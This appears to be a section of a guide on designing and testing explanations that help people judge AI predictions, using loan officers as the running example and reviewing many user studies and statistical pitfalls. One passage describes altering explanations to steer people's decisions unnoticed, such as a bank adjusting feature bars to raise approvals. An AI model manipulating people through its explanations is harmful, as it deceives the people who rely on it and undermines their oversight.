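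Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tested a related display on film reviews. An AI labelled each review positive or negative, and LIME highlighted the ten words that mattered most to the label. Some of these were words such as "this" and "to", which have no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film. The researchers greyed such words out in three steps:

1. People looked at ten sample reviews. Some picked out the words they considered relevant, and others agreed or disagreed with the words the AI had used.
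2. The researchers fitted a small logistic regression to these answers, to predict which other words people would consider relevant.
3. In new reviews, highlighted words kept their colour if the regression classed them as relevant and turned grey if it didn't.

The grey words stayed readable, so people could still see that the AI had used them.

In the first study, with 118 participants, greying out words based on each person's own answers made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and mistakes were concentrated on two of them. People who critiqued the AI's words approved 51.9 different words on average, while people who had to name words themselves gave only 11.1, mostly positive ones such as "masterpiece". With so few words, the regression greyed out words like "best". An open question is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to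 de-emphasize, though it is still a good way to discover features that the model lacks.

The second study had 161 participants and based the greying on the majority view of the people who had critiqued the AI's words. On randomly drawn reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% without greying to 81.8% with it, and over-reliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. The published figures imply that people followed right predictions about as often with greying (95.1%) as without it (93.6%), so they were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones when words were greyed. On the original 20 reviews, greying again had no significant effect.

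The gain probably came from the words that kept their colour. When the AI was wrong, 35.9% of the ordinary highlights supported the correct answer, compared with 43.5% after the words people considered irrelevant were greyed out. Those words had contributed more to the AI's mistakes than to the correct answer. Lai and colleagues think the greying worked because participants understood film reviews well, and doubt it would work with input from people who know little about the task.

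Half of the predictions in these studies were wrong by design. If participants behaved the same way when the model had its usual accuracy of 85.2%, joint accuracy would be about 91% with greying and 88% without it. Nobody judged the reviews without AI, so the study cannot establish complementary performance. Loan applications would need a more complicated regression, because the same feature can count for one applicant and against another.

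### When a good fit hides the AI's mistakes

If a designer removed the grey words altogether, the explanation would show only reasons that people already accept, whether the prediction was right or wrong. In the example where the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, officers objected 20 times and were right 12 times, which raised the pair's correct decisions to 84. If the display hid every clash with the officers' beliefs, they would have nothing to object to, and the pair would fall back to 80 correct decisions.

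For officers whose objections were right only 4 times out of 20, hiding the clashes would raise the score from 68 to 80. Showing no explanation would also raise it to 80, without giving officers the false impression that the AI reasons as they do.

Fitting an explanation to beliefs can also preserve a prejudice. Suppose most officers wrongly think applicants under 25 are unreliable. A display that emphasises whatever officers consider relevant would show age in full colour each time it counted against a young applicant. The bars in Bauer and colleagues' investment game had a similar effect when they confirmed people's suspicion of competitive borrowers.

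The opposite mistake is just as easy. If officers consider postcodes irrelevant to repayment, the same display would grey out the postcode in cases where the model uses it as a stand-in for ethnicity.

Someone could exploit this to influence people's decisions. Li and Yin used their network, which predicts how people respond to a prediction and its explanation, to alter explanations to steer people towards chosen decisions. The alterations worked whether the aim was to help people or to mislead them, and people often noticed nothing odd. A bank that wanted more approvals could adjust the bars in its explanations in the same way, and its officers would still appear to be making the decisions.

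Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Sun therefore separates faithfulness (whether the explanation reflects the model's actual computation), plausibility (whether people find it coherent) and utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). Fitting an explanation to people's beliefs almost automatically makes it more plausible, so the designer has to check faithfulness and utility separately.

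Lai and colleagues propose some safeguards. Where faithfulness is critical, designers can highlight parts of the original explanation instead of removing any. People should keep control over what they see. Input can come from domain experts or from a panel chosen to represent the users. The researchers leave open how to stop developers from deliberately misrepresenting a model.

A bank could add a rule against greying protected features and their known proxies, whatever officers think of them. It could also store the original bars alongside the displayed ones so that an auditor can compare them.

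### Showing the AI's track record

People with no beliefs about the features cannot judge the bars, but they can use information about the AI's errors. Chen and colleagues recommend including this information in the explanation, such as a note that the AI is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important word in its prediction.

A bank could produce such notes from past applications that it did not use to train the model. For each application, the designer records which feature had the longest bar and whether the prediction was right. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time overall, but in only 62 of the 100 applications where an obscure credit index had the longest bar. The display can then show "right in 62% of similar cases" beside that bar.

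An officer can use this note without having an opinion about the index. An officer who would be right about this applicant 70% of the time should normally defer to the AI, but after reading the note should prefer their own answer when the two disagree. An officer with no view of the applicant should still follow the AI, because being right 62% of the time is better than a coin toss. Overruling the AI without a view of the applicant would be justified only if its rate were below 50%, and a developer who found such a rate should repair the model.

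The note needs a large sample, because the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 applications and about 17 with 30. If the designer picks the feature with the worst record out of eleven, part of that record will be due to chance, so the displayed rate should come from a fresh set of applications. Chen and colleagues did not test the idea on people.

### Teaching people before they start

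Training takes longer than reading a note, but it can give people beliefs of their own. In the experiments on fake hotel reviews, Lai and colleagues compared no training with five tutorials that used written guidelines, ten worked examples or both, with 80 people per condition. One guideline was that genuine reviews describe a room's layout and location more specifically than fake ones.

The researchers chose the ten example reviews in three ways: at random, to cover as many influential words as possible, or to repeat important words after a gap, a teaching technique known as spaced repetition. A fifth group had both the guidelines and the spaced examples.

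Accuracy was similar after every tutorial, including those with carefully selected examples, and only the guidelines and the random examples were significantly better than no training. Interviews with 16 students suggested why. All 12 who had worked through examples were confused about why certain words counted as signs of a fake, and they made up reasons to help themselves remember. Several just memorised words. Students who had read the guidelines wanted to keep them on screen while they worked.

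In a second experiment, another 480 people took the combined tutorial and then judged reviews with different kinds of help. Highlights that didn't show the direction of each word's effect were no better than no help. Highlights coloured by direction clearly improved accuracy, and adding the AI's prediction did not improve it significantly further. Even after training, people evidently needed to see the direction of each word's effect. But the best score was similar in an earlier experiment without these tutorials, so the training may add little once people have highlights and predictions.

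A deep-learning model classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly, more than the simple classifier used in the other experiments, but people performed better with the simple classifier's tutorials and explanations.

The AI happened to classify all ten training reviews correctly, so participants had no chance to learn where it fails. A bank that trains its officers should include some of the AI's mistakes and give a reason for each pattern it teaches.

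### Answering a mistaken belief

Ordinary bars are a weak way to correct a mistaken belief that someone holds confidently. Confident property experts gave little weight to a SHAP value that contradicted them, and players of the investment game went back to a contradicted belief once the bars were no longer shown.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried a more direct approach. They explained why the AI's answer was better than the one the person probably had in mind. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people, given each person's fitness, goals and preferences. The explanations came from a system with four parts:

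- An AI model recommends an exercise.
- A second model, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicts what most people would choose.
- A comparison step finds the respects in which the two exercises differ for this person.
- A language model turns those differences into a short text.

One fictional person, Natalie, is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants read on screen that many people would choose resistance training, while the AI suggests pilates. The explanation given is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out intensity and group exercise, which an ordinary explanation would also cover.

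The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. People who saw these contrastive explanations improved their own skill at the task significantly more than people who saw ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Another group chose an exercise first and then read a comparison with their own choice. They learned about as much, but felt less competent and autonomous. A designer without enough data to predict people's answers could therefore ask for them instead, with those drawbacks.

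It is less clear that anticipating the misconception caused the gain in learning. People who saw comparisons with their predicted choice learned more than a fourth group, who saw comparisons with an exercise picked at random, but the difference was only marginally significant. Part of the benefit may come from reading a short comparison of any two options. Buçinca and colleagues used one model of the average person for everyone and think personal models might do better. They measured only short-term learning.

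A loan decision has only two answers, so predicting that an officer would reject an applicant reveals little about the mistake behind the rejection. The designer would have to use the measured beliefs instead. If many officers overestimate the risk of self-employment, a note might read, "Many officers would reject this applicant because she is self-employed. Of past self-employed applicants with similar savings, 91% repaid." The second sentence gives the officer information about borrowers, whereas a bar would show only that the model disagrees.

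This format is dangerous when the AI is wrong, because the officer then reads an argument against their own correct answer. The comparison step can help, since it also lists the ways the person's likely answer is better. The designer should show that list every time, as in Natalie's case.

### Bringing in what the model lacks

An officer may know something the bars cannot show, such as that an applicant's employer is about to close. The simplest help is a line under the bars listing relevant facts the model did not use, such as interview notes or the purpose of the loan. The designer can find candidates for this line in officers' answers to the open question about what they look at.

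Such a line would remind officers where they have information the AI lacks. It could also give them an excuse to overrule the AI on weak evidence. When officers overrule it, the bank should ask which outside fact they relied on and later check whether those decisions were right more than half the time.

To sort facts into the bars and the list, the designer can test whether adding each fact to the AI's output improves predictions, and whether adding it to officers' unaided decisions does. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests using explanations to draw attention to information that adds little to the AI's predictions but a lot to people's decisions, because the AI has already used it and people have missed it. If a fact instead adds a lot to the AI's predictions but little to officers' decisions, officers are using it and the model lacks it, so it belongs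 in the list.

In their house-price experiment, Guo and colleagues added highlights to SHAP values to show people what they had missed. Their method, ILIV-SHAP, measures how much the prediction for one case adds to the information in people's unaided decisions, and shows how each feature affects that added value. Combining ILIV-SHAP with ordinary SHAP values improved people's performance more than SHAP values alone did. A bank can use a pilot to collect the unaided decisions required for this method.

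Sometimes an explanation supplies little of the information people are missing. In one example from the decision-theoretic work by Guo and colleagues, the features contained unused information that could have raised people's expected score by about 0.12, but the explanations on their own added little of it. In that situation, the display has to send people back to the case itself, for instance by linking each bar to the relevant page of the application.

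*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma and Zheng, 2024) describes an assistant that, unlike these displays, lets the person respond. The person first gives an opinion on each aspect of the case, then discusses with the assistant the aspects they disagree on, and finally updates those opinions and the decision. A language model handles the conversation and gets its information about the case from a separate prediction model.

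In an exploratory test on graduate admissions, people relied on this assistant more appropriately and performed better than people with a conventional explanation. The assistant combines several changes, including requiring people to form an opinion first, so the comparison cannot show which change helped. In a bank, the same structure would let officers raise the news about the employer, even if the prediction model could not use it.

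### Other forms of explanation

People still need a belief or evidence that separates right predictions from wrong ones, whatever format the explanation takes. Counterfactual explanations, for example, describe a change in the features that would change the prediction, such as "with a floor area of 120 square metres, the AI would have predicted more than €400,000". An interval version gives a range, say 115 to 130 square metres. Both show the direction of an effect, so people can compare them with their mechanism beliefs. But both come from the model alone, and Theorem 2 applies to them as it does to SHAP bars.

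In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) gave 236 people an AI's house-price predictions, either without an explanation or with one of three types: importance scores, single-point counterfactuals or intervals. Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. They found no significant differences among the three types of explanation, although they call intervals superior.

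In a later part of the experiment, participants could set the price themselves or let the AI do it. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations when all ten features were visible, but not when the researchers hid three of them. The interval group was no better than the others at predicting the AI's output or at pricing houses without its help. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so the better estimates could come from following the AI more often. The researchers did not measure what participants believed about houses.

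Splitting the AI's advice by data source seems more promising, because someone who knows bodywork well could check the part based on photographs. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict, and half also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, which meant that people couldn't use agreement to spot errors.

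| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: followed the AI when it was right | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: overruled the AI when it was wrong | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed: followed the AI when it was right | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagreed: overruled the AI when it was wrong | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the two verdicts agreed, people took this as confirmation and caught fewer of the AI's errors, while visible disagreement made almost no difference. Both verdicts came from the same language model, so they were not independent. Half of the participants also saw explanations in words, which raised accuracy slightly, again by making people follow correct advice more often without helping them catch errors. Even the group with both additions was right only 66.9% of the time, below the AI's 75%.

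The reassuring display made wrong predictions harder to reject, which is also a danger with explanations fitted to beliefs. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, telling people what a conflict implies about the AI's reliability, and explaining the conflict instead of defending each verdict. A designer would first have to check that the AI is wrong more often when the verdicts conflict.

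Explanations in words can work better when people have something to check them against. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or call for more research. Everyone could open the two documents the verdict was based on. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

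The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. Explanations reduced this checking. People without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got explanations. The experimenters had removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable. A bank that offers supporting documents should therefore show where they come from.

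In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people who knew far more about their task. In 24 trivia matches, teams of experienced players answered a question, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and written explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% afterward. Always picking the better AI answer would have given 77.6%.

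The players still had trouble judging explanations. Gor and colleagues measured 57 properties of each explanation and tested how well each one predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose the AI's answer. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were among the best predictors of a right answer. The teams' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. The only property among the six best predictors of both was whether the explanation rested on evidence from the question. These are correlations, so adding such evidence to an explanation might not have the same effect.

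Agreement with an AI misled these experts too. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI repeated it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. But the players improved with practice. When the two AI systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% of the time by the end, after several rounds of seeing which systems tended to be right.

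## Testing whether the person and the AI do better together

An explanation that suits officers' beliefs can still lower joint accuracy, so the designer has to test it before officers use it on real applicants. A single overall score isn't enough, because the same behaviour can help or harm depending on how often clashes with those beliefs coincide with the AI's errors.

In this illustrative example, the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and its explanation clashes with officers' beliefs in 20 of the 100. When the AI is wrong, officers overrule it in 70% of clashing cases and 20% of matching ones. When it is right, they overrule it in 40% of clashing cases and 5% of matching ones. The table compares a model whose explanations clash more often when it is wrong with one whose clashes are unrelated to its errors.

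| AI's prediction | Explanation | Share overruled | Clashes track errors: cases | Overruled | Clashes unrelated to errors: cases | Overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Clashes | 70% | 12 | 8.4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Wrong | Matches | 20% | 8 | 1.6 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Right | Clashes | 40% | 8 | 3.2 | 16 | 6.4 |
| Right | Matches | 5% | 72 | 3.6 | 64 | 3.2 |

If the clashes track errors, officers correct 10 wrong predictions per 100 cases and overturn 6.8 right ones, so joint accuracy is 80 + 10 − 6.8 = 83.2%. If the clashes are unrelated to errors, officers correct 6 and overturn 9.6, so joint accuracy is 80 + 6 − 9.6 = 76.4%, below the AI's 80%. Yet officers follow the AI about equally often, in 83.2% of cases in the first scenario (the same as the joint accuracy by coincidence) and 84.4% in the second.

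The designer therefore needs to measure the four overruling rates in an experiment. The designer also needs the number of cases of each type, which can come from past applications.

### A test protocol

1. Measure the officers' beliefs some weeks before the test.
2. Draw cases at random from past applications with known outcomes that the model was not trained on. Keep the AI's real predictions and explanations, including its real errors.
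3. Mark each explanation as a match or a clash for each officer, using a rule written down beforehand.
4. Randomly assign officers to decide alone, with the prediction only, or with the prediction and the explanation. Calculate the AI's own score on the same cases.
5. Tell everyone what counts as a good decision, and score them by that standard.
6. Before collecting data, write down the main comparisons, the number of officers and cases, and the reasons for excluding anyone.

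In Step 4, the difference in performance between the explanation group and the prediction-only group measures what the explanation adds. If one of these groups sees the AI's confidence, the other should see it too. Complementary performance requires the explanation group to beat both the officers working alone and the AI working alone.

The prediction-only group also helps the designer measure the effect of explanations that clash with officers' intuitions. An explanation may clash mainly for unusual applicants, whose predictions officers would doubt anyway. Because the prediction-only group judges the same applicants, the designer can see how often officers overrule those predictions without the explanation. If officers overrule 30% of them without the explanation and 70% with it, the explanation accounts for 40 percentage points. In the income experiment by Chen and colleagues, most comparisons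 changed both the prediction and the highlight, so they could not isolate the explanation's effect.

Comparing the results with those of officers who decide alone shows whether the AI misleads people or the cases are just hard. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that when the AI misjudged a defect, testers who saw its output were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for testers working alone. When the AI's description was also wrong, the figures were 9.8% and 30.6%.

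Step 5 is easy to overlook. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers cannot call participants' decisions worse or biased if the scoring depends on information the participants never received. For example, if a default costs the bank five times as much as a lost customer, loan officers need to know that before they decide.

Step 6 matters because a clash can be defined in many ways, and one of them may produce a significant result by chance. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the joking example of a researcher who gets p = .14, then splits the sample by the age of participants' fathers and gets p = .048.

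The unaided decisions also allow a comparison with an approach that needs no explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person decides if they disagree. Suppose officers are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first officer and the AI are then both right in 56% of cases, and the second officer correctly settles a disagreement in another 26.6%, so the procedure is right in 82.6% of cases.

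People and AI tend to make some of the same mistakes. Even so, the procedure outperformed ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with advice that included explanations. It requires a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A bank could reasonably ask whether a new display does better than this procedure.

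### What agreement, trust and accuracy measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found little consensus on how to measure reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI.

| Measure | What it tells the designer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | How people feel about the AI | What they do with its predictions |
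| Agreement | How often the final answer is the same as the AI's | Whether the AI was right, and whether the person already agreed |
| Switching | How often people change their answer to the AI's | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Relative AI reliance | How often people who start out wrong switch to a correct prediction | How often they resist a wrong one |
| Relative self-reliance | How often people who start out right resist a wrong prediction | How often they accept a correct one |
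| Final accuracy | How often the decision is right | Why it is right or wrong |

Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views of reliance. In the traditional view, anyone whose final answer repeats the AI's mistake has over-relied on the AI. But an officer who had already expected the applicant to repay may have made the same mistake while ignoring the AI. The appropriateness view avoids this problem by counting only cases where the person's initial answer differs from the AI's, and the two relative measures come from this view. Only two of the studies used the dominance view, which is about whether the AI's influence improved or worsened the person's decisions.

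The two relative measures are only informative together, because someone who never listened to the AI would score 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance. Across the ten datasets, Berger and Analytis's team found that people kept their correct answer in 80% of cases where the AI wrongly disagreed, but switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it rightly disagreed. They mostly stuck to their own answers whether or not the AI was right.

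The designer also needs to know how common each situation is. In the same data, the AI rightly disagreed with the person in about 21 of 100 cases and wrongly disagreed in about 13. Based on those averages, people ended up right in roughly 7 + 10 = 17 of the 34 disagreements, while the AI alone would have been right in 21.

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring joint performance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. People may also spot an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and checked an AI's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their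 own ratings about as often after a wrong output (21%) as after a correct one (17%), so noticing errors apparently did not make them more selective about when to revise.

### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two reasons for a poor joint score. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they may follow it the right number of times but in the wrong cases.

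Suppose an officer and the AI disagree about 40 applicants, 20 salaried and 20 self-employed. The AI is right about 18 of the salaried applicants but only 6 of the self-employed ones. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the salaried applicants and the officer on the self-employed ones, and be right 18 + 14 = 32 times. An officer who followed the AI on 20 applicants chosen at random would follow it just as often but be right only 20 times on average, compared with 24 times if they always followed the AI.

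Guo's team reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions and found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed.

In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even someone who always chose the correct answer when the two disagreed would barely have outperformed the AI alone. Participants working with the AI therefore had almost no chance of doing better than it did alone. A designer can check for this problem in a pilot before running a full test.

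### An experiment that recorded three decisions per case

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026), 27 master's students in science and engineering fields solved up to 16 visual puzzles by choosing which of eight panels completed a pattern. They answered each puzzle and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 three times, first on their own, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing an explanation.

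| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

If the researchers had measured only confidence, they would have concluded that the explanation helped and the prediction didn't.

This three-step design is efficient because it compares each person with themselves. But nobody got a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of more time to think. A control group could have paused and answered again without seeing an explanation.

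The explanations also differed from feature lists. One was a written rationale from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other was a heatmap for a network trained on such puzzles. Nobody measured participants' beliefs.

Participants read that the AI was about 76% accurate, but comparing their own 49.8% accuracy with that figure is probably unfair. Each block of eight puzzles ended early once a participant's initial answers had differed from the AI's four times. The appendix covers 206 trials, which it describes as disagreements of this kind. Its percentages fit the AI being right on 108 of these trials and wrong on 98, an accuracy of only 52%. Participants were right on 50.0% of them after seeing the AI's prediction. This is so close to 49.8% that both figures may come from the same trials, in which case participants did about as well as the AI. Researchers should always calculate the AI's accuracy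 on exactly the cases that people judged.

The researchers found no sign that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, but with so few participants, this is weak evidence. The estimated odds ratio was 0.83, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.86, so there could be a considerable difference in either direction. The researchers had not calculated the required sample size in advance, and they advise caution about this result.

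### How many people and cases

Even the simplest comparison needs about 2,300 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 83.2%. If each officer decides 50 cases, that means 46 officers per group. In practice it takes more, because decisions by the same officer resemble each other and so aren't independent.

It usually takes more data still to show that an explanation affects wrong predictions more than right ones. Statisticians call such a difference between two effects an interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the arithmetic for equal-sized groups:

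| Rise in overruling, wrong predictions | Rise in overruling, right predictions | Data needed to detect the difference, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 15 points | 16 times |
| 30 points | 10 points | 4 times |
| 40 points | 0 points | The same |

If 20% of the predictions are wrong instead of half, estimating the difference equally precisely takes about 56% more decisions again. An underpowered study also tends to overestimate the effects it detects. In the 16-times case, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the difference, and the estimates that reach significance average more than three times the true value.

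Many studies have too few participants to reliably detect an interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 psychology studies and found a median 18% chance of detecting an interaction of typical size. Some researchers hide this problem by reporting that an explanation had a significant effect on wrong predictions but not on right ones. This does not show that the two effects differ. To show that, they have to test the difference itself.

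MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* objects that interactions are no harder to detect than other effects of the same size. Its simulations also show that varying a factor within each person makes interactions with that factor easier to detect. The protocol has this advantage because every officer sees both right and wrong predictions, and most will see both matches and clashes.

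Adding more officers cannot make up for using too few applications. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* warns that tests can be seriously biased if researchers treat the participants as a sample but not the cases. In the film-review study by Lai and colleagues, greying out words helped on randomly drawn reviews but not on the original set of 20. Officers should therefore judge different, overlapping sets of applications, and the analysis should allow for variation among both officers and applications.

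### Too many AI errors

Experimenters often include extra AI errors so that participants have something to catch. This can make a harmful display look useful. If the AI's accuracy is $a$, people overrule a share $r$ of its right predictions, and they correct a share $w$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{joint accuracy}=a(1-r)+(1-a)w$$

In the example where clashes are unrelated to errors, $w$ is 30% and $r$ is 12%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the pair scores 76.4%. If the person behaves the same way but the AI is right only 50% of the time, the pair scores 59%, nine points above the AI.

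A second group of experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* has this weakness. On law-school admission questions, people who saw the AI's answer and its written explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer. The researchers had chosen six questions the AI got right and four it got wrong, so its accuracy was 60%. People who saw the explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. If they behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the pair would be less accurate than the AI alone once the AI's accuracy passed about 81%. The experiment also had no group answering without the AI, so it cannot establish complementary performance even at 60%.

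Recalculating the score for a realistic error rate is better than ignoring the problem, but it assumes people would behave the same way if the AI made fewer mistakes, and they may not. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) started from the hypotheses that people use an AI less after seeing more errors, and that errors on easy tasks discourage them more than errors on hard ones. The main test should therefore use the AI's real error rate. A designer who needs more errors to study can put them in a separate experiment.

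### Who takes part, what they do first, and for how long

Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used people without expertise in the task, mostly crowdworkers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers tended to gain less from AI than other participants, although that analysis was exploratory. Feature explanations pose a more specific problem because a crowdworker and a loan officer hold different beliefs, so the same bar can contradict one person's beliefs and match the other's. Crowdworkers can help find confusing labels in a display, but they cannot show how the display will affect loan officers.

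Stating beliefs can make people more critical, so some officers should skip those questions. Asking for an unaided answer before each prediction raises a similar problem. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) argues that showing the advice together with the question can produce artificially high over-reliance, because people have less reason to engage with the task. But if officers at the bank will see the application and the prediction together, at least one group in the test should too.

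Attention checks can also change behaviour. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to select the features the AI had highlighted before making their final decision. This confirms that they read the explanation, but officers at work could skip the explanation. A designer could limit such checks to a few practice cases.

Most experiments are too short to show what happens once people get used to a display. In the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined, the typical experiment had one session, no practice and 30 cases. Of the ten studies that gave feedback on correct answers, only three tracked how people's use of the AI changed. When an experiment finds no average effect, an early loss and a later gain could have cancelled out.

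The designer should report accuracy separately for early and late cases and repeat the test after a few months of use. At the end, officers should also decide some cases without the AI, so the designer can see whether the display has changed their own judgement. If officers see the correct answer after each case, the test will overstate how much they can learn at work, where feedback is slow.

### Judging someone else's study

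- Find the AI's accuracy on the cases people judged. Its accuracy on a general test set is not a substitute.
- Look for a group that saw the same predictions and confidence scores without the explanation. If there isn't one, the study cannot show what the explanation added.
- Look for people working alone. Without them, the study cannot show complementary performance.
- Check how often the AI was wrong, and recalculate joint accuracy for its usual error rate.
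- See whether anyone measured participants' beliefs, and when. A "clash" that the researchers merely assumed may not have been one for many participants.
- Ask whether clashes were more common when the AI was wrong. If they weren't, more overruling is no reason to expect better decisions.
- Treat higher trust, confidence or agreement as a finding about those things only.
- Count the cases as well as the people, and be wary of a null result from a small sample.
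- Check that the researchers tested the difference between two effects directly, and that they planned to do so.
- Compare the participants, the stakes and the feedback with those in the workplace where the AI will be used.
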